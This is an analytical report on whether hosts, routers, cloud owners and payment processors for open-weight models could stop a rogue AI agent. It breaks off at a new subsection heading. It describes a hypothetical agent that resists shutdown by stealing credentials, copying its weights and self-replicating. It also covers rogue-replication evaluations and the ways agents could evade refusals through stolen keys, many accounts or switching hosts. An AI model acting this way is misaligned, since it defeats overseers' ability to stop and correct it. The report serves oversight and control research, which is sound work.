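# Third-party hosts and routers for open-weight AI models, and whether they can shut an agent off

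## How open-weight models are sold by the token

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Google, Mistral, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have all released models this way. The large ones need more computing power than most people own, so companies called hosts run them on graphics processors (GPUs) they own or rent and sell access over the internet. Routers forward each request to one of many hosts and give the customer a single account and bill. Some requests come from people typing into a chat window, and a growing number come from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and act on its output.

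The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch off a copy that somebody else is running. If an agent built on such a model causes harm and no responsible operator steps in, the developer can do little, but the firms that sell the agent computing power can still refuse to serve it.

### Weights, inference and tokens

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they hold whatever the model has learned. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* puts the file for a large model at up to several hundred gigabytes. A developer who publishes that file usually keeps the training data and code private, so people in the field distinguish open-weight models from fully open-source ones such as OLMo, from the research institute AI2. Most of the licences are permissive. Of the main model families AI Central surveys, only Meta's Llama has a custom one. Once other people have copied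 the file, the developer has no technical means to recall it.

Inference means running the finished model to produce output. Software first splits the text into tokens, which The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter* describes as the basic unit of AI use, each roughly a fragment of a word. The model computes which token is likely to come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. Each pass uses the weights, so all of them have to be in fast memory. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes, more than a single GPU holds, so a host spreads them over several. Hosts can also store each parameter less precisely, which saves memory but may make the output worse.

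Sellers charge for open-weight models by the token. OpenRouter (2026), a New York company that calls itself the first and largest marketplace for models, reports that it handles more than 10 trillion tokens a day. That total includes closed models; open-weight models made up about a third of its traffic in late 2025. OpenRouter lists prices per million tokens, usually one for prompt tokens, which the customer sends, and another for completion tokens, which the model generates and which include any hidden reasoning before the answer.

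### How an agent uses a model

A program uses a hosted model through an API, an address that accepts requests in a fixed format. Each request includes an API key, a code that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who has the key can spend the account's money. One customer can hold many keys, and OpenRouter lets customers create and manage them with software, so revoking one key blocks less access than closing the account.

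The agent itself is a program that makes these requests in a loop. It sends the model a goal, a list of tools (such as running a command or opening a web page) and a record of everything done so far. The model returns text that either names a tool to run or gives a final answer. If the text names a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back. The loop continues until the task ends, the money runs out or somebody stops the program.

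The agent resends its history at every step, so the host charges for that history each time. Suppose a host charges $1 per million prompt tokens and $2 per million completion tokens. A step with 50,000 tokens of history and 1,000 tokens of new output costs 5.2 cents, before any discount for repeated text. A thousand such steps cost $52.

An agent has two parts, which usually run in different places. The program, with its files, passwords and notes, can run on an ordinary cheap server. The model runs on a host's GPUs and, apart from temporary caches, stores nothing about the agent between requests. If the host refuses the agent, the agent can no longer choose its next step, but the program and its records stay where they are. The loop can restart if the program finds another source of the same model.

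### The path of one request

OpenRouter's customers pay in advance by buying credits. New customers can sign up with a Google or GitHub account or with MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow purchases of $5 to $25,000 per transaction and name two payment processors, Stripe for ordinary payments and Coinbase for cryptocurrency. OpenRouter charges a fee on these purchases and adds no markup to the hosts' prices.

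Doubleword's *How Billing Works* describes how another inference seller takes payment. The customer pays on a page run by Stripe, which notifies the seller. The seller then raises the customer's balance and restores any API access it had blocked. Stripe receives the card details and the amount but doesn't need to see any prompts. It can decline the payment or drop the seller as a client. But customers pay in advance, so someone whose card is declined can keep using the API until their balance runs out. At the prices above, a single $25,000 purchase covers roughly 480,000 steps.

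Once the account has credit, the agent's program sends the router its first request, which contains the API key, the model's name and the prompt. OpenRouter's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists the network address the request comes from among the data the company collects, along with contact details and transaction records. By default, OpenRouter stores only metadata about each request, such as token counts and response times, and not the text. It also commits to screening requests in transit for child sexual abuse material, including those from customers who have chosen zero data retention (a promise not to store prompts or outputs after answering), so a router can inspect a prompt without storing it.

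Request metadata can hint that an agent is at work. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic without access to the text, using records that showed whether a request had used tool calling. Ordinary applications also use tools, so tool calling doesn't prove that an agent is involved, and a router can't tell from it what the agent is for.

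The router also has the widest right to refuse service. OpenRouter may revoke a key, block a particular input, cut a customer off from one model, or close the account for any reason or none, with or without notice. It may also suspend access to a model at the request of the model's provider. Hosts on its list get an API for reporting accounts that abuse their machines. These are contractual rights, and they are little evidence of how often or how quickly the company uses them.

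Next the router chooses a host. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the company by default measures each host's real price, speed and reliability from recent traffic, then picks one at random, with better hosts more likely to be chosen. If the host fails to answer, the router tries another.

The chosen host receives the prompt so that it can run the model, but it learns much less about who sent it. OpenRouter works as a proxy, so the connection comes from the router, not the agent's own server. OpenRouter tries to pass on the country of origin but says it cannot always get it right. It also sends a hashed identity, a scrambled code that stands for the customer. A customer that is itself an app can add a label for each of its users. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, the company includes that label in the hash and never forwards it raw. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*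 (2026) describes a similar code at a second router, meant to let a provider act against a single end user.

If these codes are stable, a host can use them to refuse one of a router's customers and keep serving the rest. Otherwise it can only reject individual prompts or stop serving the router, and dropping the router would lose it a lot of legitimate business. Some intermediaries hide their users on purpose. DuckDuckGo, for example, removes its users' network addresses from their chats before passing them on, so model providers see only that the requests come from DuckDuckGo. When a customer buys directly from a host, the host has the customer's account, payment record and network address.

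Many hosts rent machines from the owner of a cloud or data center, or rent space and power there for their own machines. Usually, the owner knows the host as its customer and can measure power use and network traffic, but has no account for the agent and does not routinely see the prompts. The owner can refuse to serve the host, which would stop the agent from using those machines but would also cut off every other customer the host serves there.

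The host returns the completion and a token count to the router. The router deducts the cost from the customer's credits and passes the text to the agent's program, which then takes its next step.

One company can own more than one layer. On 19 August 2026 Stripe confirmed that it was buying OpenRouter, a large router, for more than $7 billion according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter promised its users that its name, product and plans would stay the same. Stripe processes OpenRouter's card payments, so after the deal a single owner could in principle match Stripe's information about a payer with OpenRouter's information about that customer's requests. The hosts would remain separate companies.

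### Three ways to run the same model

Buying tokens is the easiest way to use an open-weight model, but it leaves the customer with the least control. The customer has an API key and some credit but does not handle the weights. The router or the host can withdraw the service directly, and the payment processor or the host's landlord can do so indirectly.

A customer can instead rent a GPU machine, usually by the hour, download the weights onto it and run the inference software there. The legal term for this kind of service is infrastructure as a service, meaning rented computing on which the customer runs software it chooses. No router or host is involved. The agent's prompts go to a machine that its operator controls, and nobody sells tokens, so nobody has a key to revoke. The machine's owner can still end the rental, and the payment processor can still block the payment. But the owner has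 less information about what the agent is doing than a host does, because it does not routinely handle each prompt.

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware does not depend on a seller of computing. AI Central presents this as a commercial advantage, since a company that runs the model in its own network avoids a provider's usage limits, price changes and decisions to retire a model. It also means that no seller can refuse service in the ways described so far. An electricity or internet supplier could still disconnect the premises, or a court could order the machines seized, but somebody would have to know where the machines are.

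The three overlap. A host is itself a firm that rents or owns GPUs and has added an API and a billing system. Under most of the licences in use, anyone with enough machines can download the same weights and sell access to them without the developer's permission.

### The contrast with a closed model

The developer of a closed model stays involved wherever the model is sold. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how OpenAI blocks individual users. An application sends OpenAI an identifier for each of its users, and when OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its policies, it blocks that identifier from its models. Every later request to GPT-5 under that identifier fails, and OpenAI currently has no way to lift the block for an individual.

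When another company sells a model such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer still decides who may sell it and on what conditions, and can retire it for everybody. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to resell its services without its express approval, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the terms under which Amazon sells Claude models, contains the same restriction. AI Central recounts that when Anthropic withdrew two Claude models from its API in 2026, every application that relied on them had to move to another model or stop working.

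This power has limits. A developer has to notice an agent before it can refuse it, and blocking an identifier stops only a user who keeps using that identifier. An agent might also switch to a different model. But every closed model has a company whose decision binds all lawful sellers of that model, and the company can decide without first finding out where the agent has gone.

No single company controls access to an open-weight model. OpenRouter alone advertises more than 80 providers. Some are developers selling their own closed models, and others are hosts that may offer the same open weights as their competitors. A customer refused by one host can try another, and a customer refused by the router can go directly to a host. Each firm can refuse service, but it is unclear whether they could together stop an agent.

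## What a shutdown point requires

A shutdown point is a party, or a set of parties able to act together, whose refusal of service stops an agent and keeps it stopped. A host that closes an account isn't a shutdown point if the same agent is working again an hour later through another firm. Four conditions have to hold: someone notices the agent, someone ties its requests to an account or customer, a firm has the authority and the will to refuse that customer, and the refusal lasts.

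### The four conditions

Hosts process every prompt, so they are well placed to notice an agent. But most programs that call a model are legitimate, so a host must also recognise when nobody responsible is in charge of a particular agent. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. A security engineer said that years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically had never really succeeded, and that lists of known threat patterns, written by people, worked better. Suspicious prompts can also mislead a host. After an autonomous agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial APIs refused the site's own investigators because their requests contained real attack commands, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

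The first sign may instead be a complaint from someone the agent has harmed, and that complaint has to reach the right firm. The victim of a break-in might have the network address of the server where the agent's program runs. The host that sells the agent tokens has an account and a payment record, but probably doesn't know about the victim. Somebody has to link the address to the account, and if the agent buys through a router, the router has to help.

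Authority is the easiest condition to meet, because the contracts already grant it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI while it is in use, based on documents from four large vendors (AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). One of the twenty is an off-switch, which includes limiting or suspending a customer. Anthropic's policy, for example, goes from slowing a customer down to suspending and then terminating its access. Ansari considers the off-switch usable now against a misbehaving user if the platform cooperates. However, the ratings are mostly one person's judgement, and a small host may have nobody assigned to investigate abuse. A host also loses revenue whenever it refuses a paying customer, so it may not be willing to use its authority.

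The refusal then has to outlast the agent's attempts to get around it, because the agent's program keeps running after a refusal and can try again. The refusal lasts long enough if somebody finds the program and turns it off in the meantime, or if the agent runs out of money or sellers.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent uses a key stolen from a company. The host may notice a jump in the company's spending and revoke the key. But the account belongs to the company, so the host has learned little about the agent, and banning the customer would punish the victim. If the agent has a second stolen key, it carries on, even though the host noticed the misuse, traced it to an account and refused it.

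An agent that runs on its unwitting owner's account is harder to notice. The owner opened the account honestly, pays on time and may send plenty of ordinary requests with the same key. One software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed expected it to become common for people to check a useful agent's work less carefully and lose track of what it has done. The owner may be a better shutdown point than the host, since a single message to the owner could be enough to get the agent stopped. If the owner doesn't reply, the host has to decide whether a suspicion justifies cutting off a customer in good standing. If the host does cut off the account, the agent might well stay shut down, because it relied on the owner's money and may have none of its own.

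A population could also spread itself over thousands of small accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a similar operation run by people. The company accused three AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account, to train their own models. A single prompt could look harmless, and the pattern became clear only across hundreds of accounts. Some accounts shared payment methods or synchronized their requests. Others were harder to link because they were of different types and reached Claude by different routes. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

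Anthropic could at least search every account on its own API for the pattern. A population of agents using open-weight models could divide the same number of accounts among dozens of hosts, and each host might see too few to detect the pattern. But the developers Anthropic accused had staff and money, and an agent population might struggle to open that many accounts.

### The argument that hosts restore control

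The optimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Agents built on open weights mostly buy inference, because running a large model themselves is too expensive or too difficult.
2. Hosts can recognise these agents and refuse them.
3. Refused agents return more slowly than hosts remove them.

If all of this is true, the population shrinks, and the hosts together are a shutdown point even though no single host is.

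Some evidence suggests that agents need to buy inference. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier-capable system needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and 72 or more for some mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Several interviewees said that models running on consumer hardware reason poorly. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that an agent using a frontier model has to send its reasoning through a small number of providers, which they call the inference chokepoint. However, only four interviews dealt with infrastructure, and the GPU figures come from one person. Even if investigators can look for agents at the chokepoint, that doesn't mean anyone can stop them there. Open-weight models also have many more sellers than the best closed models do.

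It is more doubtful that hosts can recognise the agents. According to Bollinger and colleagues, requests to AI providers are now so common that somebody watching the network would notice only unusual scale or timing. One of their interviewees thought it futile to try to tell agents from people by technical traces. Hosts have more information than an outside observer because they can see the account and inspect the prompts. Anthropic says it detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. But Ansari judged 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against a better-resourced one and only three against a user with the resources of a state. Nobody knows how well resourced a real agent population would be.

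A host's refusal has one clear advantage over safety training. Anyone with the weights can retrain an open model to comply with harmful requests, but an account suspension works outside the model. Ansari points out that retraining doesn't remove the suspension unless the adversary also controls the platform.

The premise about how quickly an agent returns has the least support. It depends on how long an account survives and how fast the agent can replace it, and Anthropic published neither figure for its own case.

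### The argument that hosts disperse control

The pessimistic argument starts from the same market.

1. Many hosts sell the same weights.
2. Switching between them is cheap.
3. At least one of them will not act.

An agent that one host refuses can therefore always find another seller, so the hosts are not a shutdown point, even if most of them behave responsibly.

The open licences make the first of these hard to dispute. Switching looks easy in principle, since the agent's program needs only a new address, a new key and perhaps a different name for the model. Bollinger and colleagues say that an agent could keep buying inference from one or more commercial providers under a pseudonym. Ansari adds that an attacker can choose the weakest vendor, while a regulator can require every vendor to match the strongest. For now, though, nobody has the authority to give orders to all of these firms.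 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the absence of a convening authority and concludes that no party could enforce a shutdown once a self-copying population was loose.

A host might fail to act because it has not noticed the agent, doubts the evidence or wants the money. An agent might also stay online even if every host means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any member of a group can take a step that affects all the others, and each acts on their own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than would be best, even if every member wants only the common good. Serving an agent that other hosts have refused is similar, since one host's honest mistake is enough to keep it running. Hosts are in a worse position than the group in the paper because they also earn money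 by serving the agent. The paper proposes a principle of conformity that discourages people from acting alone. For hosts, this could mean honouring each other's refusals, but then a customer refused by mistake would lose access everywhere.

Both arguments can accept that most hosts would refuse a rogue agent. They disagree about whether the remaining hosts could keep the population going.

### A simple model

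Suppose n hosts sell a model, and each blocks the agent population with the same probability q, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them block it is q multiplied by itself n times, or q^n. The chance that at least one stays open is therefore:

1 − q^n

If each host is quite reliable, blocking with probability q = 0.95, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one of ten hosts stays open. With 80 hosts, the population has about a 98% chance of finding an open one.

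Modest improvements at each host don't help much. For an even chance that all 80 hosts block the agent, each would need to block it with a probability of about 99.1%. For a 95% chance, each would need about 99.94%. Few systems that depend on noticing a stranger's misuse are that reliable. Any one model probably has fewer than 80 hosts, but the pessimistic argument holds with a smaller number.

### What the model leaves out

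Hosts don't decide independently. They may get the same warning or obey the same law, and Anthropic says it shares technical signs of abuse with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. If 80 hosts always made the same decision, the chance that any stayed open would be 5%, the same as for a single host. On average, four hosts would fail to block whether they decided independently or together. If they decided independently, the population would nearly always find an open host, whereas a shared decision would rarely fail but would leave all 80 hosts open when it did.

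For the same average blocking rate, differences between hosts can make it more likely that the population finds an open one. If ten hosts each independently block 95% of the time, the chance that at least one is open is about 40%. If nine always block and the tenth blocks half the time, the average is still 95%, but the chance rises to 50%. A single host that never refuses anybody raises it to 100%, and an agent can search for that host.

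The formula also assumes that one open host could serve every agent. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate 5 million output tokens a day. If it writes 1,000 tokens at each step and resends 50,000 tokens of history, as in the earlier example, it takes 5,000 steps and its host must process about 255 million tokens. Ten thousand such agents would need 2.55 trillion tokens a day, about a quarter of what OpenRouter reports for its entire service. A small host couldn't serve that many, though it could probably serve a handful. If only one host stayed open, a small population of agents might therefore keep running as before, while most of a large population might sit idle. The other hosts would still not be a shutdown point, because the agents still running could restart the rest later, but they would have prevented a good deal of harm in the meantime.

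Money also limits the population. Bollinger and colleagues put the cost of that very active agent at about $75 a day, counting only its output. At the illustrative prices used earlier, the output would cost $10, but the history would add $250. Discounts for repeated text could reduce this considerably. Without them, ten thousand agents would spend $2.6 million a day, so they would need a large income or stolen computing power. If they had to keep paying for new accounts, they might run out of money while other hosts were still available.

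The last omission is time. Suppose the population opens accounts at a rate of *a* per day, and hosts close each account in use at a rate of *r* per day. The number in use settles at *a*/*r*, where openings equal closures. With 100 new accounts a day and a closure rate of one half, that is 200 accounts. Doubling the closure rate to one cuts the number to 100, but no finite rate brings it to zero while somebody keeps supplying new accounts.

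The result changes if the agents have to pay for new accounts out of what they earn through existing ones. Suppose each working account earns enough to buy g new ones a day. The population grows if g is greater than r and dies out if g is smaller. The optimistic argument holds only if g stays below r and nobody outside replenishes the population. The closure rate may also fall over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the evolutionary point that copies better at avoiding detection will replace the others, so the accounts that survive the first round of closures could be the hardest to find.

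### Rogue replication

In November 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, published a threat model (an account of how some harm could come about) called rogue replication. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term for a scenario in which one or a few agents become able to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. They then produce a population that outlives its original task and runs without anyone's authorisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that METR had studied parts of this in its 2023 evaluations, where GPT-4 and Claude could use websites to acquire computing power, set up basic inference servers and persuade people to solve the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out.

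Bollinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical escape by a closed model. An agent inside an AI company learns that a coming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. It obtains extra computing through requests that look legitimate, uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to an outside cloud, and starts making copies of itself. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. The copies pay for more computing with cryptocurrency they earned by reporting software bugs.

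An agent doesn't need to steal a model whose weights are open, and with hosted inference it doesn't need to run the model either. Bollinger and colleagues recognise this second route, in which the agent only has to maintain access to one or more inference providers. Each new copy is an ordinary program with some notes and an API key, which is much easier to duplicate than a rack of GPUs, but it depends on a provider that can refuse to serve it.

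According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, monitoring API calls and shutting down servers stop working once an AI can replicate reliably. This is most plausible for copies that run on hardware nobody can find. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI inside a data center is relatively simple, but stopping one that has spread across personal computers may not be feasible. Copies that buy tokens are closer to the data center case, although somebody still has to work out which data centers are serving them.

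Later controlled evaluations, in which agents attempted to replicate, have made self-copying more credible. But *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that an agent acting on its own initiative faces more barriers than a person who deliberately releases a self-copying agent. A person can also keep supplying accounts and money, and in that case removing copies never brings their number to zero. The paper also notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards.

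In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real case of an AI system operating outside human control. They advised spending nearer-term detection money on finding agents that organisations deploy themselves and then stop supervising properly, since those need no new capabilities. Such an agent has a genuine account and uses somebody else's budget, so a host that knew something was wrong could probably stop it with one refusal.

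## How traffic is spread across hosts and routers

In the simple model of independent hosts, all hosts were equal. Real hosts differ in size, which affects how many firms would have to act. If three hosts carried nearly all the traffic, their abuse teams could interrupt most agents in an afternoon, at least until the agents found another seller. The same interruption would require decisions by eighty firms if each carried a small share of the traffic.

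Market concentration also differs among developers, routers, hosts, GPU owners and payment processors. One developer could make the most popular model while dozens of hosts sell access to it, and all of those hosts could rent their GPUs from the same two clouds. Figures on developers are the easiest to find, but for open-weight models they are the least useful for identifying who could shut an agent off.

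### Two measures of concentration

The top-k share is the combined market share of the k largest firms. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how those firms divide their share among themselves and how many smaller firms there are. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index takes account of every firm. To calculate it, square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

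A monopoly scores 10,000, and n firms of equal size score 10,000/n. Squaring gives large firms extra weight.

Take a hypothetical market with nine hosts. The four largest have 30%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the traffic, and the other five have 5% each. The top-four share is 75%, and the index is:

900 + 400 + 225 + 100 + (5 × 25) = 1,750

Dividing 10,000 by 1,750 gives 5.7, so this market is about as concentrated as one with five or six equal hosts.

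Suppose customers reach these hosts through three routers, one with 80% of the requests and two with 10% each. The index is 6,600 for routers and still 1,750 for hosts. No host handles more than 30% of the traffic, but a single decision by the largest router could interrupt an agent that uses it, whichever host is serving the agent.

Neither measure shows where a refused agent could go next. A tenth host that had 0.1% of the traffic and never refused anybody would add 0.01 to the index, but it might be the only host that mattered to a small population of agents.

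A large population would need more capacity, so the sizes of the remaining hosts would matter. Suppose a population produces 1% of all traffic in the nine-host market, spread across the hosts in the same proportions as other traffic, and the four largest hosts refuse it. Moving all of the population's traffic to the five small hosts would increase their load by only 3%. Even a fairly concentrated market could have room for a population of that size.

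### The OpenRouter and a16z study

Much of the public evidence about this market comes from OpenRouter. A study by Aubakirova and colleagues used its request records, which identify the model, the host and any tool use. The records covered about two years, but most of the analysis ran from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers totaled prompt and completion tokens by week, counted a model as open if its weights were public, and grouped models by where their developers were based. They used billing location to estimate where customers were, and found that more than half of the usage came from outside the United States. This method is unreliable for some customers because of shared company accounts.

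Open-weight models reached a third of traffic by the end of the year, but their average share over the whole year was lower. Chinese open models averaged 13.0%, other open models 13.7%, and closed models from outside China 70%. The Chinese share rose from a low of 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Use jumped when developers released major models and stayed high afterwards. The researchers took this as a sign that customers were using the models for real work and not just trying them out.

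The study lists the ten open-weight developers with the most tokens. The shares below are percentages of those ten developers' combined total.

| Developer | Tokens (trillions) | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.37 | 42.5% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5.59 | 16.5% |
| Meta | 3.96 | 11.7% |
| Mistral | 2.92 | 8.6% |
| OpenAI | 1.65 | 4.9% |
| MiniMax | 1.26 | 3.7% |
| Zhipu AI | 1.18 | 3.5% |
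| TNG Tech | 1.13 | 3.3% |
| Moonshot | 0.92 | 2.7% |
| Google | 0.82 | 2.4% |

These shares give an index of about 2,367, roughly what four developers of equal size would produce, and a top-four share of 79%. But the shares are yearly totals, and the mix changed a lot during the year. At the start of the period, two DeepSeek models regularly accounted for more than half of open-weight tokens. By the end, no single model had more than 25%. MiniMax went from no traffic to a substantial amount within a quarter, and Aubakirova and colleagues concluded that customers found it easy to switch. Customers who change models that readily would probably change hosts too.

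Three of the study's five authors worked for OpenRouter and the other two for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in the finding that customers use many models and switch often, because those customers need a router. The token counts could still be accurate, and outsiders can analyse the daily totals that OpenRouter publishes for each model. But data from a single router can't establish the study's claim that OpenRouter's size and diversity make its data representative of how people use language models in general.

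### Growth in 2026

The study's figures went out of date quickly. Isshiki (一色), who edits the Japanese technology site Deep Insider, read the weekly totals off OpenRouter's public charts and found a 23-fold increase, from about 4.9 trillion tokens in the week of 8 September 2025 to about 115 trillion in the week ending 6 September 2026. *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, the French business site JDN's own analysis of OpenRouter's data, gives a rise from about 21 trillion tokens a month in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion eleven months later, which fits Isshiki's reading. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* puts the total for the week of 5 to 11 October 2026 at 172 trillion.

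Growth on this scale would make an agent population of a given size harder to notice by volume alone, and hosts could probably serve it more easily. The hypothetical ten thousand very active agents would need a quarter of the daily volume that OpenRouter advertises, but only about a tenth of its traffic in October.

Much of the increase seems to come from programs. The journalist Isshiki doubts that people typing into chat windows could account for it and suspects software that calls models repeatedly. This is an inference, but ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* ("Chinese AI models have captured 61% of the global market") reports that by February 2026 agentic work made up more than half of the tokens that models on OpenRouter generated.

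Open-weight models probably now account for the majority of OpenRouter's traffic. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of a Hugging Face announcement, reports that their share of tokens rose from 26.8% to 71.7% in a year. An AI-written summary is a poor source for figures this precise. The 26.8% nearly matches the average in the OpenRouter study, whose two groups of open models add up to 26.7%, but it is lower than the one-third share the study reports for late 2025. The size of the increase therefore depends partly on which weeks count as the start.

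OpenRouter's own data make it plausible that open-weight models process most of its tokens. Its *LLM Rankings* list the ten models that processed the most tokens in the week to 6 September 2026. Together they processed about 75.6 trillion tokens, or 66% of Isshiki's total for that week. One of the ten, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, is closed. The other nine came from Tencent, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Nvidia and Xiaomi, which all release open weights. If all nine are open-weight models, they accounted for about 55% of the week's tokens, and any open models outside the top ten would add to that share.

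Vercel's AI Gateway, a second router, shows a similar shift. Open-weight models rose from 13% of its tokens in April 2026 to 56% in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. They accounted for only 14% of spending, because closed models cost about eight times as much per token on average. Anthropic alone received 64% of spending, which is enough to put the index for developers above 4,000 when measured by spending.

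Tokens are the better measure of how much computing an agent population could obtain, but spending is more relevant to whether a seller would turn a customer away. A customer who uses a cheap open model heavily may bring in little revenue, so the seller would lose less by refusing that customer than one would expect from the token count.

The market for open models may also have become more concentrated since the study. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens in the October week that Global Times describes, or 24% of OpenRouter's total. If open-weight models still had about 70% of all tokens, this model had about a third of open-weight traffic, well above the 25% that was the most any open model had in late 2025. That week could be exceptional, though, and the model's use had jumped 60% since the week before.

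### Missing shares by host

The number of hosts is uncertain even for OpenRouter. The paper version of the 2025 study gives more than 60 providers, while the web version by Aubakirova and colleagues gives more than 70. The current figure of more than 80 includes sellers of closed models, so it doesn't show how many firms sell any particular open model. It also leaves out hosts that sell only to their own customers.

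Hosts' shares of traffic would be more useful than a count, but they are hard to find. OpenRouter must have them, because its record of each request identifies the host. Its public rankings divide traffic by model and by developer, so they don't show how hosts split the traffic of a popular model such as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which has a 24% share. DeepSeek sells its models through its own API as well as releasing the weights. If it served all of V4.1 Flash's traffic itself, that would add 576 points to the index for hosts, and one company's refusal would interrupt nearly a quarter of the traffic. If twelve hosts served 2% each, they would add only 48 points, and it would take twelve refusals to interrupt the same traffic.

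The owners of the GPUs are even harder to count. Au notes in *Stripe buys OpenRouter, Nvidia buys Hugging Face* that OpenRouter has no GPUs or data centers of its own, and some of the hosts it uses rent theirs. If the nine hosts in the earlier example all rented from two clouds, and each cloud carried half the traffic, the index would be 5,000 for GPU owners, compared with 1,750 for hosts. Each cloud could then interrupt several hosts at once. Payment processing may be similarly concentrated, since Stripe handles card payments for both OpenRouter and Doubleword, but two sellers are too few to estimate a market share.

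Hugging Face, where developers publish most major open-weight models, used to run its own router, which let customers call those models without downloading them. *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026) announced in November 2026 that OpenRouter's router was replacing it. Customers still use a Hugging Face key, but their requests to language models now pass through OpenRouter, which Stripe agreed to buy shortly before Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. The switch clearly made routing more concentrated, and it didn't require a change in the number of hosts. A customer with an account at each company may think they have two independent routes to a model when both depend on the same router.

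### Traffic that routers do not see

OpenRouter states that its rankings cover only traffic through its own service, not purchases from a model provider's API. They also exclude requests that customers keep private. Large companies often buy directly from developers or through the big clouds, which may be why OpenAI was not the leading developer on OpenRouter in any month JDN analyzed. The rankings also miss Chinese customers who buy directly from Chinese companies, so they can't show how much of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's total business goes through OpenRouter. A Chinese model could have a very different set of hosts in China.

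News reports often leave out these limits. Global Times presents the 172 trillion tokens as the total for AI models worldwide, though the number comes from OpenRouter. It gives 86.74 trillion for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones, which together make up only 61% of that total. The 61% in ITC.ua's headline is a separate figure, the Chinese share of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's ten most popular models that week (5.3 trillion of 8.7 trillion). All models on the service processed 12.1 trillion, so the Chinese models in the top ten had about 44% of OpenRouter's traffic and an unknown share of the world's.

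Self-hosted models leave no record with a router or a host, but downloads give some idea of their popularity. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combines downloads with other measures, including how many new models people have built from each open model and its share of the inference market. Across about 1,500 leading open models, it finds that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Downloads don't measure use, however, because someone may download a model once and run it for years, or never run it.

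Router data probably undercounts small models the most, because people have much less reason to buy tokens for a model that fits on a laptop than for one that needs several expensive GPUs. Large models can therefore look more dominant in router data than they are across all uses. This matters less for estimating what hosts could do about highly capable agents, which are likely to need large models. An agent that can run on a small model may not need a host at all.

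Free models distort the totals in the other direction. A developer may offer a new model for free to attract testers, and customers then send it work they wouldn't have paid for. In late August 2026, Ox Alpha, a free model from an anonymous developer, reportedly reached a weekly total of 17.5 trillion tokens within days of its release. Such surges can change a weekly ranking completely, but they don't explain the growth over the whole year. JDN calculates that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of OpenRouter's traffic. The September top ten includes two free versions, one from MiniMax and one from Nvidia, which together had about 7.5% of that week's tokens.

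Free access also leaves an agent less constrained by money, although request limits make free models unsuitable for heavy use. Isshiki runs a program that translates research paper titles and has kept it on free models for about six months. When OpenRouter's free models aren't available, the program uses the free tier of Sakura Internet, a Japanese company, and it would pay OpenRouter only if both failed. OpenRouter's data cover its own free and paid models but not Sakura Internet's free tier.

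Router data omits large corporate contracts, but this may not matter much here because an agent without a responsible operator couldn't easily sign one. It also omits requests made through small direct accounts at hosts, which is a more serious gap because an agent might be able to open such an account.

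## Whether one host can replace another

The pessimistic argument depends on hosts being substitutes, meaning that an agent refused by one host can switch to another with the same model and lose little. Every host can start from the same published weights, but each chooses its own hardware, software and settings, which affect how fast the model answers, how much text it can take in and how often it is right.

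### Why the same weights behave differently

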